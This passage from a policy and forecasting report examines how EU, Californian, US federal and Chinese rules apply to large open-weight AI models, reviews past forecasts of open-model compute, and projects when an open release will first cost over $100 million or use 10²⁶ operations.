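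The Act is more lenient towards open-source models below the threshold. A developer that publishes the weights and describes the architecture under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A model with systemic risk loses the exemption whatever its licence. Kimi K3's licence alone would probably disqualify it, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some businesses to negotiate separate commercial terms.

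None of these duties forbids publication, and the paperwork costs little compared with a $100 million training run. The duty to reduce systemic risk is harder to meet, especially for an open developer, which has to do nearly all of the work before release. A closed developer can do much of it after launch by monitoring its customers. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, that would mean removing it from the official download page and from cooperative hosts, but people would keep the copies they already have.

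A developer that dislikes the EU's rules can exclude the EU from its license. In its Llama 4 terms, Meta withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, though the weights were still available online.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law to address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing risks that could kill more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

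Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the framework the law requires must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights. That duty targets theft, so it doesn't prevent a developer from releasing the weights on purpose. Nearly all the state and international frameworks that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares require similar protection. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

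### Which open models cross the thresholds

A budget of $100 million buys 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than four times the European threshold but less than half of California's. Even on the most favourable assumptions about prices and utilisation, it would not reach California's threshold. Reaching the European threshold costs about $22 million, and reaching California's costs about $225 million.

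| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Grok-2 | about 3 × 10²⁵ | probably | probably not |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | unpublished | almost certainly | very unlikely |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ before post-training | probably | no |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ before post-training | probably not | no |
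| Kimi K2.5 | about 5.9 × 10²⁴ | probably not | no |

Kimi K3 would cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations with 16 trillion training tokens, about half of what Moonshot used for K2.5, and would need 160 trillion to cross California's. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training falls 3 per cent short of the European threshold, so even modest post-training would take it over. Amazon's Ergo would cross the same threshold at about 30 trillion tokens and Meta's Muse Spark Open at about 40 trillion, both plausible amounts. If xAI publishes Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ operations, it would probably be the first open-weight model over California's threshold.

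Compute is a poor measure of danger here. GLM-5.3, the model in the Firefox experiment, probably builds on GLM-5, so it may be below both thresholds. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its capabilities, but California's definition depends on compute alone. As chips get cheaper, California's law should start to cover $100 million models by about the end of 2028.

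### The American argument over Chinese models

American export rules have so far not restricted published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered some closed models' weights but excluded published ones, as the LessWrong post *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration abandoned that rule a few months later.

Within days of Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that U.S. officials were considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them outright, such as procurement limits and security warnings. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises that report, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List the year before. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that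 another proposal would have made companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

An Entity List designation might have done less than its supporters hoped. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, and downloading a public file doesn't involve sending the company anything. A designation would have put Moonshot's revenue-sharing agreements with American cloud companies at greater risk than the weights.

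On 24 July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published a letter opposing "premature restrictions on open models". They wanted the United States to build its own open ecosystem instead (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Lawfare counts more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, organised the letter. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. Anthropic did not sign, but said it opposed a ban. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, replied that the rules Anthropic does favour would remove everything that makes open models useful.

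The White House sided with the signatories, at least on American models. On 4 August, officials showed AI companies a framework for testing powerful models before release, based on an executive order from June. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that their developers take part voluntarily. The exemption makes some sense because open models have trailed the closed frontier in hacking ability. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

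Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the industry campaign went too far. It agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That is the better position for a model near the frontier, because only testing before release can still change the outcome.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation or banned Chinese models from commercial use. Congress was working on narrower limits. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using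 models from ten named Chinese companies, along with "derivative models" made from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Neither measure was law, and both would shrink the American market for a model like Kimi K3 without stopping Moonshot from publishing one.

### The bills pending in December 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three broader bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

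| Bill | Main mechanism | Likely effect on an open release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Could stop it outright |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government testing, safety standards and liability | Could stop it, or make it too risky for the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, no binding federal standards | More likely to delay it |

Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights in any of the three bills. The bills' reach would depend largely on the compute threshold. A House draft from June covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than roughly 10²⁶ operations, according to the LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. A similar threshold in the new bills would leave out $100 million models for now.

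Some of the proposed powers are poorly suited to open models. In their outline of the SAFE AI Act, its sponsors promised emergency authority to stop models that pose an immediate danger (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). An emergency order would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act counted unauthorised access to weights as a safety incident, but that test means little once a developer has authorised everyone to access them.

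Liability might deter an open release more than any licence. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A closed developer can limit this liability by monitoring its model and shutting it down, but an open developer would be responsible for copies it can't see, which strangers may have altered. Unless the final text protects developers from liability for other people's changes, a cautious company with a lot to lose, such as Amazon, might well stop publishing its larger models.

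None of this was close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. The three bills also let states pass stricter rules.

### Where a blocked release would go

American law can do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights from China. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public within the country and exempt research that provides no such service. They require security assessments for services that could sway public opinion, but publishing weights seems to fall outside them. In any case, the rules did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Beijing could still restrict such releases if it came to see the best Chinese models as strategic assets or feared their use against Chinese networks.

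A Just Security article about export bans argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access but do little to prevent domestic misuse. Another Just Security article, on technological power, predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China.

That is probably right about models in general, but less so about nine-figure ones. If American law kept Amazon, Meta and Nvidia from publishing large models, Chinese developers would gain more of the open market, but with cheaper models, because they have less money and fewer chips. The first open release that clearly cost $100 million would come later, and more likely from China.

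## What forecasters predicted and what current trends imply

Public forecasts cover the question of when open models will match costly frontier models much better than the question of whether a nine-figure model can be released openly. Most come from Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into a community estimate, and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Forecasters were roughly right about how capable open models would become, but they greatly overestimated how much computing those models would need.

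### Forecasts of capability

The Metaculus question *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* had 63 forecasters and resolved yes about two years before its 2027 deadline. The final forecast of 99 per cent is weak evidence of foresight, because Llama 3.1 405B had already come out by then.

*Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) set a harder test and drew 126 forecasters. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025. The yes must depend on a loose definition of "frontier", since no open model had caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview by 1 January 2025. Metaculus annulled the part about 2026 before 1 January 2026, so the annulment can't reflect how open models were doing on that date. More likely, the definition had become too hard to apply.

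In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that open-source models would soon be "unbeatable". Manifold's prediction market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* had 403 traders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, judged it, and it resolved no at the end of 2025. A yes required open models to be decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient. They could meet this condition by filling the leaderboards while the successors to GPT-4 and Claude fell far behind, or by accounting for most business spending on running AI.

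The spending test puts cheap models at a disadvantage. One trader argued that Kimi K2 Thinking matched the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost. At that price, open models would have to process more than 80 per cent of all tokens to take half the spending, so they could do most of the world's AI work without LeCun winning the bet. Traders in a second market, Manifold's *Will opensource AI win through 2025*, also disagreed about which measure should count. One thought open models had already won, or at least drawn level, on tokens processed. Another replied that the market's creator had also listed real-world use and prestige as criteria.

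Forecasts for 2027 are less favourable to open models. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gives open-weight models a 13 per cent chance of holding first place on a major general leaderboard for at least a quarter of the year, and a 35 to 45 per cent chance of leading briefly. These chances differ so much because the median lead lasts only about seven weeks. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead ever on the ECI lasted only a little over three months. FutureSearch made its forecast when GLM-5.2 was the best open model, so Kimi K3 might have raised the estimate somewhat.

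In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert also expected the leading American companies to pull clearly ahead, despite strong evidence of recent open models' capabilities. It is too early to say whether he was right.

### Forecasts of compute and cost

Forecasters underestimated the compute and cost of training closed models. Tamay (2022) asked on Metaculus how much compute GPT-4 would take. The community's estimate was 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the answer was 2.1 × 10²⁵. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following*, the median forecast for 2023 was $128 million. The answer was $178 million, which was within the middle half of the forecasts ($60 million to $214 million). For later years, the median forecasts were $379 million, $873 million and at least $1 billion, the top of the question's scale.

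Forecasters made the opposite mistake about open models. The Manifold market *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model* was about the best model with freely available weights on 1 July 2025. The table gives the odds at two points before the deadline. The later odds come from another copy of the Manifold page.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Earlier odds | Later odds |
|---|---|---|
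| Below 3 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 4% |
| 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 7% | 12% |
| 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 8% | 15% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 38% | 33% |
| Above 10²⁶ | 41% | 35% |

The strongest candidate for best open model on that date was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Even in the later odds, traders gave only a 12 per cent chance to the range containing that estimate and 68 per cent to at least seven times as much compute. Only five people traded, so these odds are weak evidence by themselves.

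Other markets leaned the same way. Manifold traders put the chance of a Chinese training run above 10²⁶ operations at 52 per cent by the end of 2025 and 85 per cent by the end of 2026. Public estimates of Chinese training runs are far below that threshold. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, one of the larger Chinese models, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. The traders probably didn't consider these odds carefully, because they gave a Chinese run above 10²⁵ by the end of 2026 only an 82 per cent chance, and every run above 10²⁶ is also above 10²⁵.

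Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* (2024) asks when the public will be able to download a model trained with some multiple of GPT-4's compute. In January 2025, the seven forecasters gave a median of August 2027 for one of the multiples, with the middle half of their forecasts between August 2026 and November 2028.

That multiple was probably a hundredfold. In a parallel Metaculus question about any release, open or closed, 21 forecasters didn't expect a ten-thousandfold increase until May 2029. A downloadable model can't arrive before the first release of any kind, so the August 2027 forecast must be for a smaller multiple. A hundred times GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations, which would cost about $4.7 billion at $2 per GPU-hour and 25 per cent utilisation. If the forecast was for a tenfold increase instead, the cost would be about $470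 million. Llama 3.1 405B is still the largest open training run with published inputs, and it used less than twice GPT-4's compute.

A simple base rate would have failed too. In Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, almost half of the models trained with more than 10²³ operations had downloadable weights. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a conservative scenario of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. Applying the base rate to that range gives about 5 to 40 open models above 10²⁶. There are probably none, because most of the open models in the paper used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations.

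Forecasters seem to have assumed that the next leading open model would start from Llama's scale. DeepSeek and Moonshot instead used mixtures of experts, which perform better for the same amount of compute. A comment on the LessWrong post *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* estimates that Kimi K3's very sparse design is equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the optimal number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of active parameters, so compute grows with the square of that number. Six times the compute therefore corresponds to about 2.5 times as many active parameters.

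Outsiders can also guess too low. The commenter assumed that K3 had 65 billion active parameters, but Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion. For the same amount of text, the higher figure raises the compute estimate by 60 per cent.

Traders did better on total size, although it is a poor guide to training cost. In Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), they put the chance of a model with at least 2.5 trillion parameters at 54 per cent. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but Willison (2026) recorded that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, almost four weeks after the deadline.

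### Why nobody has forecast the release itself

Nobody seems to have asked forecasters directly when a developer will publish the weights of a model that cost $100 million. The closest question, on Manifold, is whether someone will train a GPT-4-level system for less than $1 million by 2030.

Comments on that question show how hard a dollar threshold is to judge. One trader argued that OpenAI's gpt-oss had already met it, with a training cost of $0.42 million. That figure must refer to the smaller gpt-oss model, because Epoch AI's estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger one implies a training cost of about $11 million. Another trader objected that gpt-oss was probably trained on a lot of synthetic data, which also costs money to generate. The reply was that companies reuse such data for many models, so only a small share of its cost should count toward each one.

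A compute threshold avoids arguments about prices but still requires someone to disclose the compute. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) covers training runs of at least 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. It relies on the developer's statement or, failing that, an Epoch AI estimate. A company could therefore pass the threshold without the question resolving yes if it didn't disclose its compute and gave outsiders too little information to estimate it. A similar question about open models would have the same problem with Kimi K3.

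### The trend line that reached zero on 3 December

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, examined a chart circulating on Twitter in mid-2026. It showed the lag between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrinking since about summer 2024. A straight line through those points reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, by Raschka's count, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

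Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't believe the trend line either. Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found an average lag of just under five months, with an almost flat trend. Most of the improvement came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

Both results can be true. If the lag on one of 18 benchmarks falls by 13.5 months, the average falls by only 0.75 months, and a rise of 0.8 months on each of the other 17 cancels that out. An index that gives coding more weight can still show a steep fall. But that fall could not continue for long, because the coding lag was already down to a month or two.

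The straight line was also a poor choice of curve, because it eventually falls below zero and a lag on this measure can't. A lag that halved every year would shrink from eight months to four and then to two, but never reach zero. The formula for a follower's wait also gives zero only if the follower's budget equals the leader's cost. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

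The line starts when the lag on this index was near its peak, which made the slope steeper and a decline almost certain. Raschka's series, which uses a different index, hardly falls if it starts in July 2024. A line fitted to the falling part of one of the cycles that SemiAnalysis describes will also fail to predict the next jump by closed models.

A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the same index in June 2026 and found that GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The calculation doesn't count leads like that of Claude Fable 5, which had come out about a week before with 60 points.

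Dborin's flat average was the better forecast. A lag of just under five months is close to the four months Epoch AI measured on the ECI in May.

### Assumptions for a projection

This projection of the largest open training run starts from Kimi K3, whose final run probably cost between $40 million and $90 million. The central case below uses $60 million, which pays for about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at $2 per GPU-hour and 25 per cent utilisation. That slightly overstates K3's compute, because part of the money went on reinforcement learning, which uses GPUs less efficiently.

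The growth rate is harder to choose, because the compute used to train leading open models fell from 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B to about 3 × 10²⁴ for *Kimi K2* a year later, then rose again. If K3 had as much training text as DeepSeek V4 Pro, its pre-training took about seven times as much compute as K2's, but one jump from a low base is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

DeepSeek's record is steadier and rests on published inputs. Its training compute rose from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4 Pro in 16 months, or about 2.2-fold a year. If the compute a dollar buys grew by 49 per cent a year, DeepSeek's spending on final runs grew about 1.5-fold a year. The slow case uses that rate, the central case uses the 2.4-fold long-run growth in frontier training costs that Cottier and colleagues found, and the fast case uses the more recent frontier rate of 3.5-fold.

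If C₀ is K3's cost, s the yearly growth in spending and h the yearly gain in compute per dollar, then after t years

cost = C₀ × sᵗ

compute = F₀ × (s × h)ᵗ

where F₀ is the compute that C₀ paid for in July 2026.

| | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of Kimi K3's final run | $40 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 1.5× | 2.4× | 3.5× |
| Yearly growth in compute | 2.2× | 3.6× | 5.2× |
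| Largest open run passes $100 million | October 2028 | February 2027 | August 2026 |
| Passes 10²⁶ operations | September 2028 | August 2027 | February 2027 |
| Passes $1 billion | mid-2034 | October 2029 | mid-2028 |

In the fast case, an open model has already cost more than $100 million. This is possible because Kimi K3.1 Pro's cost includes K3's. If K3 cost $90 million and Moonshot then spent another $24 million on training, the total was $114 million. The total would be only $84 million if K3 cost $60 million.

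In the slow case, an open model passes California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations shortly before one passes $100 million in training cost, because chips are so much cheaper by then.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest at their central values.

| Assumption changed | $100 million | 10²⁶ operations | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 cost $90 million or $40 million | September 2026 to August 2027 | April to December 2027 | April 2029 to March 2030 |
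| Spending grows 3.5× or 1.5× a year | December 2026 to October 2027 | May 2027 to March 2028 | October 2028 to July 2033 |
| Compute per dollar grows 1.49× or 1.2× a year | no change | August to October 2027 | no change |

The $100 million date depends about equally on K3's cost and on the growth in spending. Growth in spending matters somewhat more for the 10²⁶-operation date, and far more than anything else for the $1 billion date, which it moves by almost five years.

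Chip improvement has less effect, but a rate of 49 per cent a year may be too optimistic for an open developer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent utilisation for pre-training on Nvidia's B300, or 18 per cent including slow restarts. At 18 per cent of its peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a B300 still performs 1.6 times as many operations per second as an H100 at 25 per cent utilisation. If it rents for more than about $3.30 an hour, however, it costs more per operation than an H100 at $2 an hour. Chinese developers may also have trouble getting such chips.

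Chip supply could also keep growth below the central case. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Juniewicz and You found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the central case, compute for the largest open run grows 3.6-fold a year, so its developer would need a growing share of the world's chips or have to put more of its own into a single run. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year from the same $60 million start, the largest open run would reach $100 million in July 2027, 10²⁶ operations in January 2028 and $1 billion around the start of 2032.

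### From a trend to an actual release

Trend lines are smooth, but developers train large base models only occasionally. Moonshot released K2 and K3 a year apart. If it releases another base model in July 2027, the central trend implies a final training run costing $144 million and using 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The first open model above that threshold might then not appear until Moonshot's following release, unless another developer releases one sooner.

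Moonshot's choice of model size gives a rough check on that figure. Active parameters rose from 32.6 billion in K2 to 104.2 billion in K3, according to ArXivIQ's summary of *Kimi K3*. The same proportional increase would give the next model about 333 billion. Training it on 33 trillion tokens would take 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $148 million at 2026 prices, or $99 million if chips improve by 49 per cent by then. The next model could therefore be another borderline case if Moonshot makes it much larger without training it on more text, although post-training would probably take the total over $100 million.

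The same method would have failed badly two years ago. Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost $85 million in July 2024 by the central count. Projecting growth of 2.4-fold a year from that figure would have put the largest open run at about $490 million by July 2026, eight times the central estimate for K3. Meta stopped publishing its largest models, and the lead passed to companies with less money and more efficient methods. The current projection could fail in the same way if Moonshot doesn't release its next model openly or runs short of money.

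Efficiency gains could also delay the open release of a $100 million model. Moonshot used its 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3, together with more compute, to build a stronger model. A developer under financial pressure could use the next gain to save money instead. It could then match today's closed models without spending $100 million, while falling further behind the newest ones.

A rich company such as Amazon could bring the dates forward just as suddenly. xAI could also do so by publishing Grok 3, though an old model would hardly change the trend in new ones.

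The first new open model whose final training run costs clearly more than $100 million is somewhat more likely than not to appear by the end of 2027. The date of the first open model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is less certain, and 2028 is about as plausible as 2027.

The $1 billion dates are the least reliable. The central date requires spending to grow 2.4-fold a year for more than three years, and open developers that depend on selling tokens are still far from being able to recover $1 billion.
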